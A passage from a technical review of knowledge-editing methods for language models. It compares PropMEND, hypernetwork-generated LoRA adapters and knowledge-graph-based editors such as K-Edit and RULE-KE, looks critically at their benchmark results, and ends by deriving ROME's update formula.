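Memorization could explain this. The 152 training entities and 31 training relations combine into only 687 questions, since each relation applies to one type of entity. The in-domain test draws on the same 687 answers and changes only the invented subject and the story around it. The test stories have about 4.6 questions each. At that rate, 4,000 training stories contain about 18,000 questions, so each answer appears about 27 times in a single pass. The hypernetwork could learn to make "Kuala Lumpur" more likely when a story mentions Malaysia.

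The specificity scores fit this explanation. In domain, PropMEND raised the score from 91.2% to 93.6%, even though a story about Elizabeth Ruiz contains no information about the capital of Malaysia. The score fell with new entities, for which the hypernetwork has no stored answers to add.

PropMEND gained 23 points on held-out relations even though the hypernetwork never saw answers for them, so memorized answers can't explain all of its improvement. But a shortcut might explain some of those points. Each story mentions three entities of the same type. A model that ignored where Ruiz spent her adult life and named the largest religion of any one of her three countries would be right about a third of the time. PropMEND's scores of 34.7% and 33.3% are close to that. Counting how often its wrong answers are correct for one of the other two countries would show whether it takes this shortcut.

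An experiment on a different editor shows that such shortcuts can greatly inflate accuracy. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a hypernetwork that writes facts into a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B. With the first fact of a chain in the adapter and the second in the prompt, the model answered 96% of two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy fell below 2% when they added a parallel chain with the same relations but different entities, so that matching the relation no longer identified the answer. Controlled RippleEdit is less vulnerable to this problem because each story already contains two wrong entities, but it doesn't rule out guessing among the three entities.

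### A larger hypernetwork and more stories

Liu and colleagues then increased the hypernetwork from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters and the training set from 4,000 to 30,000 stories.

| Test set | 163M parameters, 4,000 stories | 3.4B parameters, 30,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| In domain | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| New entities | 34.7% | 42.2% |
| New relations | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Both new | 17.7% | 17.8% |

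The larger editor answers nearly every in-domain question, far more than the same model does with the story in its prompt. It also improves when only the entity or only the relation is new, with a recovered share of about 0.67 in each case. When both are new, it doesn't improve. The equivalent experiment on the small Llama model gave a slight gain, from 18.3% to 20.9%.

The hypernetwork and the number of stories increased at the same time, so the results can't separate their effects. The extra stories also used the same entities and relations, so each of the 687 answers now appeared about 200 times per pass. This makes memorization easier and gives the hypernetwork no new kinds of consequence to learn from. Training on hundreds of relations might still work much better than training on 31.

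Some evidence from a related task supports this. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks on 1.25 million questions they generated from a knowledge graph with 822 relations. They held out three whole subject areas: philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering. As they enlarged the language model that received the facts, performance on the held-out areas improved faster with a hypernetwork than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. But they taught the model a fixed body of facts during training rather than editing one fact afterwards.

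Covering more relations would mean repeating the meta-training, which typically took Liu and colleagues about 10 hours. On the Qwen model, PropMEND is about 27 seconds faster per edit than full fine-tuning, so it would take about 1,300 edits to make up for the training time. One model may not remain stable after that many edits. Dhankhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which editors that transform gradients, as MEND does, made models unstable beyond about 1,000 facts. Spreading the edits across many separate copies of a model would avoid this limit.

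### Which changes to MEND mattered

Liu and colleagues changed one part of PropMEND at a time to find out which parts produce its gains. They used a less compute-intensive version that edits only five layers in the upper middle of the Qwen model.

| Version | In domain | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer PropMEND | 56.7% | 30.6% | 28.4% | 14.0% |
| Paraphrases replace propagation questions | 10.6% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 10.2% |
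| Inner loss covers only the answer | 42.5% | 30.0% | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| Edits go to the top five layers | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% |

When the outer loss uses paraphrases instead of questions about consequences, the in-domain score drops from 56.7% to 10.6%, and scores stay within 3 points of the unedited model on every test set. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on training with questions about consequences. This is strong evidence against the idea that a good enough editor will learn to propagate facts without such training. It also fits the weak results on new relations, since the editor may learn mainly the kinds of consequences it was trained on.

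The change to the inner loss matters less. Computing the loss on every token of the story adds 14 points in domain and 6 points on new relations, but gives no reliable gain when the entities are new. Moving the edits to the top of the model lowers the score on all four sets. When both the entities and the relations are new, the score is then less than a point above the unedited model's.

### How new the relations are

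In Controlled RippleEdit, the unseen relations appear only in the second half of the question. All the stories come from 14 templates, two for each type of entity, and the test sets use the same templates as the training set. The hypernetwork has therefore been trained on many subjects who spent their adult life in some country, but not on questions about that country's largest religion. The experiment doesn't test edits that themselves use an unfamiliar relation, such as one company suing another or a drug treating a disease.

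Several of the seven held-out relations also have a close relative in the training set:

- The held-out question about the name of a language's alphabet or script is nearly the same as a training question about its writing system.
- An organization's headquarters is held out, but training asks where people established the organization, which is often the same city.
- A country's largest religion is held out, but training asks for the religion of a person.

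The entities overlap a little too. The giant panda is a held-out species, while the panda is a training species.

The hypernetwork hadn't seen the held-out relations, but the language model probably had. In the filtering step, Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model on ten examples of each of the original 48 relations. The 500 extra questions for Qwen were also meant to strengthen its knowledge of the relations. All the methods compared used the same prepared model, so the ranking is fair, but the scores might be lower on a model without this preparation.

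All of this makes the test easier than a real change of subject matter would be, and PropMEND still recovers only a fifth of the gain from prompting when both parts are new. But the hypernetwork trained on only 31 relations, and none of the models had more than 3 billion parameters. The low score is therefore better evidence about this training set than about the method's limits.

### Meta-training the model itself

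Another way to use the same training data is to drop the hypernetwork and prepare the model's own weights for future edits. 芝, 磯沼 and colleagues (2026) (Shiba and Isonuma in Roman letters) did this in *言語モデルにおける知識の連鎖的編集を促すメタ学習手法*, a Japanese paper on meta-learning for chained knowledge editing. They wanted starting weights θ from which ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact would also teach its consequences:

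$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{new fact}}(\theta), \qquad \text{choose } \theta \text{ to minimize } L_{\text{consequences}}(\theta')$$

In their inner loop, the model takes ten such fine-tuning steps on the new fact. The outer loop measures the loss on a question about a consequence and adjusts the starting weights θ to reduce it. An exact adjustment requires second derivatives, which take too much memory for a large model, so they use a common approximation that computes the gradient at the edited weights θ′ and applies it unchanged to θ. After one pass through the 4,000 training examples, each edit is plain fine-tuning and takes 1.7 seconds.

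The test on unseen relations used Llama-3-8B, with out-of-domain questions from Controlled RippleEdit and with MQuAKE, which was not used for training. The last column covers 213 cases where the edit changes the first fact of a two-hop chain, so the new object is an intermediate step rather than the final answer.

| Method on Llama-3-8B | Controlled RippleEdit, out of domain | MQuAKE, all | MQuAKE, first fact edited |
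|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 5.1% | 9.7% | 37.6% |
| ROME | 12.9% | 16.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.4% | 28.6% | 36.2% |
| CaKE | – | 52.4% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuning after meta-training | 47.1% | 49.2% | 73.2% |

Meta-training raises the out-of-domain score from 17.4% to 47.1%. This score isn't comparable with PropMEND's 17.7%, because the model is at least five times larger, each edit is a single sentence instead of a story with three facts, and an answer counts as correct if the expected text appears anywhere in the first ten tokens. The meta-training experiments didn't include PropMEND.

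The 47.1% is probably also too high, because it depends on training only the ninth layer, which 芝 and colleagues chose by its score on the same out-of-domain questions. When they trained the feedforward blocks of all layers instead, the model reached 71.6% in domain and 6.3% out of domain. This is a more extreme version of PropMEND's pattern, and they likewise suspect that the model overfit the training data. Restricting the update to one early layer may help because it leaves the model less room to store answers.

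The MQuAKE results are more convincing because MQuAKE was not used to choose the layer. On the 213 cases, meta-training doubled the accuracy of fine-tuning. CaKE, which fine-tunes on generated text that applies the new fact, does badly on these cases, and Shi likewise found it no better than plain fine-tuning on questions of this kind. On all of MQuAKE, however, CaKE does slightly better than the meta-trained model. Many cases in the full dataset have longer chains, several edits at once, or an edit to a later fact in the chain, and the meta-training examples contain none of these. Meta-training seems to carry over to a new dataset more easily than to a new form of question.

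The experiment doesn't show how much of this is propagation, because meta-training gives the model thousands of two-hop questions to practise on and the fine-tuned model it was compared with had no such practice. A fairer comparison would train the fine-tuned model on the same questions without any edits. The researchers also didn't measure specificity, which matters more here than for PropMEND because meta-training permanently changes the model before anyone makes an edit.

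They did find that out-of-domain accuracy tends to rise with model size and is higher for newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 than for Llama 2 and GPT-2. When both the entities and the relations were new, PropMEND's scores hardly changed between models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but that range may be too narrow to reveal an effect of scale.

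## Can a hypernetwork write facts into an adapter?

MEND and PropMEND compute a gradient from the new fact and transform it. Other hypernetworks need no gradient to make an edit. They take a text as input and output a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass, usually in under a second. The model can then answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt. Models with these adapters are good at recalling what the text states. There is much weaker evidence that they can combine the new facts with what they have already learned, and the adapters often fail to replace a fact that the model has learned strongly.

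### Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork to imitate the effect of a prompt. Their training compares two versions of the same frozen model θ. The teacher answers a question x with the document c in its prompt. The student sees only the question, but its weights include H(c), the adapter that the hypernetwork generated from the document. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to minimize the difference between their answers y:

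$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This objective is called context distillation. It normally requires training a new adapter for every document, which takes 40 seconds to several minutes. Doc-to-LoRA does most of the computation once, during meta-training on millions of documents with about ten generated questions each.

Making an adapter starts with running the frozen model on the document, which produces a vector for every token at every layer. Eight learned queries then attend to these vectors. Each query's result becomes one row of A and one column of B, so the adapter has rank 8 regardless of the document's length, unless the document is very long. The program splits very long documents into chunks, and each chunk adds 8 to the rank. The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters, and the Gemma model used in the main experiments has 2 billion.

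*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It appends 148 learned memory tokens to the text and runs the model over the whole sequence. A small transformer then turns the memory tokens' vectors into an adapter for every linear layer. This transformer passes information between layers in both directions, whereas Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's adapter from the activations entering that layer.

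SHINE trains first on 6 billion tokens of ordinary text, which the adapted model has to reproduce or continue, and then on question answering. For the largest question set, a language model wrote 15 questions and answers about each text, with instructions to make every answer extractable from the text. Such questions never require a fact from the adapted model's own memory. PropMEND lost nearly all of its gain when its training questions were no longer about consequences, so one might expect SHINE to have trouble with them too.

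*Internalizer* (2026) applies the approach to a large model, using a hypernetwork to write adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With the adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents when given the preceding tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without it. But this test measures recitation, and the hypernetwork has not yet been trained on real tasks.

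### Multi-hop questions about one document

SHINE does well on three standard multi-hop tests. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

| Test | No document | Document in prompt | SHINE adapter | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 68.7 | 59.0 | 0.77 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 36.3 | 28.5 | 0.68 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 48.7 | 60.2 | 1.55 |

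Liu, Wang and colleagues included all three datasets in SHINE's training, so the hypernetwork had already seen questions of the same form and learned how their answers are worded. The model with the document in its prompt had no such training, so the share of 1.55 doesn't mean that an adapter is better than reading the document.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86% of the score that the model gets with the document in its prompt, though it was trained only on shorter documents. It took 0.2 seconds per document, while context distillation with five generated questions took 73 seconds and reached 70%. These percentages don't subtract what the model can answer without the document. By the same measure, SHINE's base model would score 57% on 2WikiMultihopQA with no document.

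More importantly, the text in these tests contains every fact needed for the answer. A model that has absorbed a passage about a film and its director can answer a question that links the two. Propagating an edit instead requires the model to combine the new fact in the adapter with a fact in its original weights.

### Combining a new fact with a stored one

Zheng and colleagues tested that combination with SHINE. They took real facts from MQuAKE that Qwen3-8B could recall, attached invented facts to them, and supplied each invented fact either in the prompt or through an adapter. Each row below covers 800 two-hop questions.

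| First fact | Second fact | Gave the final answer | Stopped at the intermediate entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Stored | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| In the adapter | Stored | 0.25% | 97.0% |
| Stored | In the prompt | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | In the adapter | 3.1% | 95.0% |

The questions in the second row are like asking for the prime minister's spouse after an edit, and the model nearly always answers with the prime minister. If we assume the unedited model gets none of these questions right, dividing the row's score by the prompt's score gives a recovered share of about 0.003. PropMEND recovers far more, even on unfamiliar entities and relations.

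The adapter's effect barely depended on whom the fact was about. When Zheng and colleagues added their parallel chain, the model named the two intermediate entities about equally often, 48% and 46%, whichever chain the question concerned. When the stored fact came first, the model did pick the right intermediate entity but didn't go on to use the fact in the adapter.

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, got a very different result with Doc-to-LoRA. One of their documents says that a fictional company is in Portland, Oregon, and answering a question about the company requires knowing the capital of Oregon, which the document doesn't give. With adapters, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 68% of such questions correctly, compared with 74% with the document in the prompt. Mistral-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model each reached 78%.

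Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Cheng and colleagues let the model write up to 64 tokens and counted an answer as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in it, so the model could name Oregon first and then its capital. Zheng and colleagues told the model to reply with only the entity. Doc-to-LoRA's training may also suit the task better, because its teacher can draw on stored knowledge when it answers. But the Oregon test has only 50 questions, so its sampling error is about 13 points either way, and it has no parallel chains to expose guessing. Running both hypernetworks on the same questions would settle which explanation is right.

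### Scaling on MegaWikiQA

The scaling study by Dhankhar and colleagues seems more encouraging about unfamiliar relations. Its dataset, MegaWikiQA, comes from Wikidata5M, a knowledge graph with 4.6 million entities and over 22 million triples. A program takes a random walk of one to four steps through the graph and turns it into a question using fixed templates. One walk goes from Marie Curie to her country of citizenship, France, then to its head of government, François Bayrou, and then to his birthplace, Bordères. The resulting question is where the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship was born.

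In training, the hypernetwork receives four facts written as sentences. One is a randomly chosen step of the walk, and the other three are irrelevant. The hypernetwork averages its representations of all the tokens into a single vector and generates a rank-4 adapter for the later half of a frozen Qwen2.5 model. Training rewards the adapted model for giving the right answer. A three-step question therefore requires two more facts from another source, such as the model's pretraining.

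Dhankhar and colleagues repeated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and fitted the final loss L to a power law in the model's size T:

$$L = a\,T^{\,b}$$

Doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 2<sup>b</sup>. For b = −0.184 this is 0.88, a reduction of 12%. The table gives each exponent with the reduction per doubling in brackets.

| Test questions | Hypernetwork | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
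|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains | −0.226 (14.5%) | −0.250 (15.9%) | −0.249 (15.9%) |
| Held-out domains | −0.184 (12.0%) | −0.151 (9.9%) | −0.183 (11.9%) |
| Held-out domains, reworded | −0.107 (7.1%) | −0.083 (5.6%) | −0.069 (4.7%) |
| Held-out domains, multiple choice | −0.171 (11.2%) | −0.119 (7.9%) | −0.101 (6.8%) |

The hypernetwork and full fine-tuning improve at practically the same rate on plain questions from the held-out domains. The hypernetwork does better when the wording or format changes, which suggests that it overfits less to the templates. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the hypernetwork can handle new kinds of facts.

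An exponent also describes how fast the loss falls, not how low it is. On familiar domains, the fitted curves give a 7-billion-parameter model a loss of about 0.43 with the hypernetwork, 0.38 with LoRA and 0.32 with full fine-tuning. A lower loss can come from greater confidence in answers that were already right, so these figures can't be used to calculate how many more answers are correct.

Enlarging the hypernetwork helped less than enlarging the model that receives the adapter. Doubling the hypernetwork's width cut the loss on held-out domains by about 7%. The largest hypernetwork for the 1.5-billion-parameter model had 2.5 billion parameters, while the one for the 14-billion-parameter model had only 2.8 billion. The overhead that makes PropMEND look impractical for large models may therefore shrink relative to model size as models grow.

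### Were the relations really unseen?

Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that hypernetworks generalize reliably to unseen entities and relations, but their experiment doesn't establish this for relations. They held out subject areas, such as philosophy, rather than relation types. They report that the test sets share no entities or triples with the training set, but don't report the same for relations. Philosophers have birthplaces and citizenships just as musicians do, so many of the relations in the philosophy questions could have appeared thousands of times in training. A proper test would remove a relation such as "place of birth" from every training domain and then ask about it.

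The held-out domains were also easier to begin with. The unadapted model's accuracy on them was about 4.8% above its average on the training domains. Dhankhar and colleagues say this is why the losses on plain held-out questions are close to those on familiar ones.

It is also unclear what the hypernetwork receives at test time. In one passage, the researchers state that they evaluate every method without any access to the body of facts, and they describe the generated adapter as fixed. Elsewhere they describe the adapter as depending on facts supplied at inference. The two readings have very different consequences:

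- If the hypernetwork gets the facts at test time, it has information that the fine-tuned models lack. The supplied fact would also often contain the answer. That is always so for one-step questions, and for a quarter of four-step ones. With equal numbers of each length, copying could answer about 52% of the questions.
- If it doesn't get them, nothing has put the test facts into the model, since none of those triples appear in training. The test then measures how well each method helps the model use what it learned in pretraining.

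Neither version measures propagation. The facts are true statements from Wikidata, many of which the model may already know, and no question requires it to abandon an old answer. The researchers distinguish their work from knowledge editing and say they don't study it. However, their dataset is large and varied. It includes only relations that give each subject a single object, but the source graph has 822 relations, so the dataset probably still covers many more than PropMEND's 31. It might make a stronger training set for an editor.

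### When the new fact contradicts an old one

An edit usually has to replace a fact the model already learned. Cheng and colleagues found that Doc-to-LoRA's adapters are much worse at this than at adding new information. The Gemma model answered 96.7% of questions about fictional entities correctly, but only 46.4% when the document contradicted a very well-known fact, such as the capital of a major country. Given a document in which the French capital had moved to Lyon, the model still answered Paris.

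They explain the failure as a contest between two margins. A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the highest. Let Δ<sub>prior</sub> be the old answer's lead over the new one before the edit, and Δ<sub>lora</sub> the amount by which the adapter shifts the scores in the new answer's favor. The new answer wins only if

$$\Delta_{\text{lora}} > \Delta_{\text{prior}}$$

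Suppose the model gives Paris a score of 18 and Lyon a score of 10. An adapter that raises Lyon by 4 and lowers Paris by 1 cuts the lead from 8 to 3, so the model still answers Paris. The same adapter would reverse a lead of 2. The hypernetwork trained mostly on documents that didn't contradict the model, so it never had to learn to make larger changes when the model strongly favors the original answer.

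Cheng and colleagues report that the inequality correctly predicted the outcome on all 194 contradictory questions. This isn't really a test, because they calculated the adapter's shift from the edited model's own scores, so the inequality only restates that the new answer scored higher. Better evidence comes from sorting the questions by the probability the unedited model gave the old answer. The new answer scored higher on 68% of the questions in the quarter with the lowest probabilities and on 16% in the quarter with the highest. Mistral-7B showed a similar drop, from 55% to 19%, though its last group had only 16 questions.

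If the adapter pushes in the right direction but too weakly, making it larger should help. The simpler of their two remedies multiplies A by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where the adapter is largest. The other first asks the unedited model the question. If the model says it doesn't know, the adapter stays as it is, and if it answers confidently, the program doubles A in the top third of layers. Neither requires retraining. The results for Gemma were as follows:

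| Method | Fictional entities | Combined with a stored fact | Mild conflict | Medium conflict | Strong conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 96.7% | 68.0% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 46.4% |
| Boosted layers | 95.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 60.9% |
| Boosted only on conflict | 97.1% | 64.0% | 78.1% | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Document in prompt | 97.6% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 63.8% |

The adapter beats the prompt on conflicts here only because Gemma's prompt doesn't include an instruction to trust the document. With that instruction, prompting reached 99.2% on the medium and strong conflicts, compared with 76.9% for the better remedy. Mistral-7B reached 98.3% on a smaller set without the instruction. SHINE's adapters also lost to the prompt when Zheng and colleagues put a different false answer in each. The model followed the prompt 57% of the time and the adapter 27%.

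Boosting did not help with questions that combine the document with a stored fact, so those questions don't seem to need a stronger edit. The experiment also doesn't test the two problems together. The combination questions concern fictional companies that contradict nothing, and the conflict questions ask only for the contradicted fact. For example, the model that had accepted Lyon as the French capital was not asked which river runs through the capital of France.

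Boosting also has side effects. Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 31.5% to 20.2% with boosted adapters made from unrelated documents. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a gate that switches the adapter off when the question and the document share no substantial word. Such a gate could hurt propagation. The question "Who leads the country where Stonehenge stands?" shares no such word with the edit "Andy Burnham is the prime minister of the United Kingdom", so the gate would switch off the edit needed to answer it.

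Making several edits at once is harder still. When Cheng and colleagues joined three contradictory documents into one, the original adapters replaced 3 of 18 facts and the boosted ones replaced 8. Merging separately generated adapters is also difficult, and Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found a likely reason. Fine-tuned adapters for different documents change the weights in nearly orthogonal (unrelated) directions, while those generated by Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE change them in similar directions. They got better results by merging the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents and generating one adapter from the merged representation.

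## How do knowledge graphs help update related facts?

An editor such as PropMEND has to learn from examples what follows from a new fact. A knowledge graph stores related facts explicitly, so changing the UK prime minister from Starmer to Burnham in the graph also changes who the prime minister's spouse is.

Researchers have tried two ways of using a knowledge graph to edit a language model. Some find an edit's consequences in the graph and write each one into the model as an extra edit. Others make a single edit whose content depends on the neighbouring facts in the graph. Both approaches have raised multi-hop accuracy by a few points on standard tests, and a method from June 2026 reportedly produced larger gains. The tests used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

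### Extra edits from the graph

Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *K-Edit*, built an editor that generates its own extra edits. For the Burnham edit, it would work as follows:

1. MEMIT writes the new triple (United Kingdom, prime minister, Andy Burnham) into the model.
2. A program looks up Burnham in the graph and collects triples that start with him, such as (Andy Burnham, spouse, Marie-France van Heel).
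3. The program joins each of these triples to the edit, which gives prompts such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is". MEMIT then edits the model to complete this prompt with "Marie-France van Heel".

Markowitz and colleagues call the prompts in the last step contextual edits. The program could repeat the process to reach facts further from Burnham, but their experiments went only one step beyond the new object.

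The prompt leaves out Burnham's name because a model that has already learned about the marriage would complete "The spouse of Andy Burnham is" correctly before the edit, so MEMIT would have nothing to change. If the prompt identifies him only as the prime minister, the model needs the new fact to determine whose spouse to name. The edit may still fail to connect the two facts, because MEMIT could link the phrase "United Kingdom Prime Minister" directly to van Heel.

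K-Edit treats that whole phrase as the subject of the extra edit. MEMIT makes its change at the subject's last token, because by then the model has combined information from the whole name. The change therefore happens at "Minister" instead of "Kingdom", which keeps facts about the prime minister's family separate from facts about the country.

The order of the edits also matters. GPT-J scored 14.5% on MQuAKE when Markowitz and colleagues made the original edit first, and 12.6% when they computed the original and extra edits at the same time. They suggest that if the model still identifies Boris Johnson as prime minister, an edit about the prime minister's spouse may change its answers about Johnson's wife.

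The prompts are easy to produce because each relation needs only two templates. One is an unfinished sentence, such as "The spouse of {s} is", and the other is a noun phrase, such as "the Prime Minister of {s}". Putting the noun phrase inside the sentence gives a two-step prompt, and nesting more noun phrases gives longer ones. With 50 relations, K-Edit needs 100 templates for chains of any length, while writing a separate template for each combination would take up to 2,500 for pairs and up to 125,000 for sequences of three.

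### K-Edit's results

Markowitz and colleagues made the edits for one MQuAKE question at a time. The "with reasoning" columns give the scores for prompts that ask the model to reason step by step.

| Method | GPT-J | GPT-J with reasoning | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | 43.4% | 42.1% | 38.1% | 43.3% |
| MEMIT | 8.1% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| K-Edit without the tested facts | 11.5% | 14.8% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
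| K-Edit | 14.5% | 17.0% | 11.1% | 18.4% |

K-Edit raises GPT-J's score from MEMIT's 8.1% to 14.5%. This relative gain of 79% is large only because MEMIT's score is so low. The unedited model scores 43.4% on the old answers, and K-Edit closes about 18% of the gap between that score and MEMIT's. With step-by-step reasoning, plain ROME does slightly better than K-Edit, at 18.1%.

The extra edits did little damage to facts about subjects similar to the edited one. With 1,000 edits made at once, K-Edit scored 79.5% on a specificity test of such facts, and MEMIT scored 80.6%. The test doesn't cover the edited subject itself, so it can't be used to detect damage to other facts about the United Kingdom.

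### What happens without the tested facts

K-Edit might do better simply because its extra edits write the answers to the test questions into the model. To test this, Markowitz and colleagues removed the triples that the questions rely on from those edits. For a question about the prime minister's spouse, they would leave out the marriage but keep, for example, Burnham's birthplace. GPT-J then scored 11.5%, retaining 3.4 points of its 6.4-point gain. Falcon-7B retained a little under half of its gain.

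With step-by-step reasoning, including the tested triples adds 6.0 points on two-hop questions but less than half a point on longer ones, because the extra edits reach only one step beyond the new object. The rest of the gain is 1.9 points on two-hop questions, 5.2 on three-hop and 4.2 on four-hop.

Editing in some facts about a new object therefore makes other facts about it easier for the model to recall. This may be because every extra edit about Burnham contains the phrase "United Kingdom Prime Minister", which could make the model associate the phrase with him more strongly. Some facts also hint at others, so an extra edit about someone's birthplace could help the model name the right citizenship even after the citizenship triple is removed.

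Markowitz and colleagues conclude that K-Edit's benefits aren't limited to the relation types in the graph. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they removed individual triples rather than whole relation types. When a question involves several edits, the extra edits may therefore leave out one person's spouse but include another's. In addition, all the test relations are common ones that Wikidata covers.

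The results for questions with a single edit are more encouraging. K-Edit has no training phase and starts each question from the original model, so removing the tested triple often leaves no extra edit with the same relation. Removing it lowered accuracy on these questions by only 2.8 points, and not at all with reasoning. A proper test of unseen relations would remove one relation, such as "spouse", from all the extra edits and score only the questions that depend on it.

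### Using rules to find consequences

K-Edit's prompts spell out the chain of relations, as in "the spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister". Many questions don't. "Who is Tom's boss?" may depend on where Tom works and who owns the company, but it mentions neither. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, designed RULE-KE for such cases. It uses rules like this one:

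$$\text{company}(x, y) \wedge \text{owner}(y, z) \rightarrow \text{boss}(x, z)$$

If Tom moves from Amazon to Twitter and Elon Musk owns Twitter, the rule produces a further edit that changes Tom's boss to Musk. The rule is only approximate, since most employees report to a manager rather than the owner, so it can write a false fact into the model.

RULE-KE gets its rules by running AMIE-3, a rule-mining program, on Wikidata. Each rule has a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to hold. For each edit, RULE-KE compares the meaning of the edited relation with the relations in the rule's conditions, so "works for" can match "company". It multiplies the similarity by the rule's score and uses the rule if the result is above 0.8. For example, a similarity of 0.95 and a rule score of 0.9 give 0.855, so the rule is used. With a rule score of 0.8, the result is 0.76 and the rule is not used.

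RULE-KE then has to fill in the missing names. If the edit changes Tom's employer to Twitter, it works forward to find Twitter's owner. If the edit changes Twitter's owner, it works backward to find someone employed there. Working backward is harder because a company has one or a few owners but may have thousands of employees. At each step, RULE-KE checks whether another edit supplies the name. If none does, it queries a language model.

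Cheng, Ali and colleagues added RULE-KE to three weight editors on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They tested the results on MQuAKE and on their own test, RKE-Eval, built from 17 rules. The scores below are for the smallest batches of edits.

| Editor | MQuAKE | MQuAKE with rules | RKE-Eval | RKE-Eval with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.6% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| ROME | 7.4% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 22.0% |
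| MEMIT | 14.3% | 18.7% | 15.1% | 29.1% |

The rules improve MEMIT by 4.3 points on MQuAKE (a 30% relative gain) and by 13.9 points on RKE-Eval (92%). The RKE-Eval gain is less impressive because every question there depends on a rule, so RULE-KE's extra edit may state exactly the fact the question asks for. When all the edits are made together, the gains nearly vanish, and MEMIT scores below 1% on both tests with or without rules.

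*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) updates the graph and the model together. When an edit names someone's wife, OneEdit also adds the inverse triple, which names her husband. It then adds triples from the surrounding graph and from logical rules, and passes them to an editor such as MEMIT. On questions one step beyond an edit about American politicians, this method raised GPT-J's score from 40.2% with MEMIT alone to 71.3%.

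This gain of 31 points is much larger than K-Edit's, but the test set comes from the same graph that supplies the extra triples, so a model can often answer by recalling a fact that OneEdit added directly. With very few extra triples, OneEdit did worse than MEMIT alone, and with too many its score fell again.

### ROME's update

Other methods put the graph's information into a single edit. GLAME, the main example, builds on ROME, which treats part of a feedforward block as a memory. When the model reads the last token of a subject, the block computes a vector k, called the key, that identifies the subject, and multiplies it by a matrix W. The resulting value, m = Wk, contains information that later layers use to answer questions about the subject.

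To edit a fact, ROME chooses a new value m<sub>*</sub> that makes the model give the new answer. It then looks for a matrix Ŵ that turns the subject's key k<sub>*</sub> into m<sub>*</sub> and otherwise changes as little as possible. If the columns of K are the keys of other subjects and the columns of M are their values, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = m_*$$

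The method of Lagrange multipliers gives a condition that the best matrix must satisfy, where λ is a vector still to be found:

$$(\hat W K - M)K^\top = \lambda k_*^\top$$

ROME assumes that the original W already fits the old keys and values as well as possible, so WKKᵀ = MKᵀ. Let C stand for KKᵀ. Substituting gives (Ŵ − W)C = λk<sub>*</sub>ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + λ(C⁻¹k<sub>*</sub>)ᵀ. Choosing λ so that Ŵk<sub>*</sub> = m<sub>*</sub> leads to ROME's formula:

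$$\hat W = W + \frac{(m_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The vector m<sub>*</sub> − Wk<sub>*</sub> is the difference between the value the edit needs and the value the block currently produces. The vector C⁻¹k<sub>*</sub> determines which other keys the edit affects. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text, and multiplying by C⁻¹ weakens the edit in directions that are common among ordinary keys.

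As a small example, let W and C both be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, k<sub>*</sub> = (1, 1) and m<sub>*</sub> = (3, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. But it turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), whereas W left it unchanged. The edit therefore also changes the output for any subject whose key overlaps with the edited one, whether or not that output should change.

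### How GLAME adds the graph

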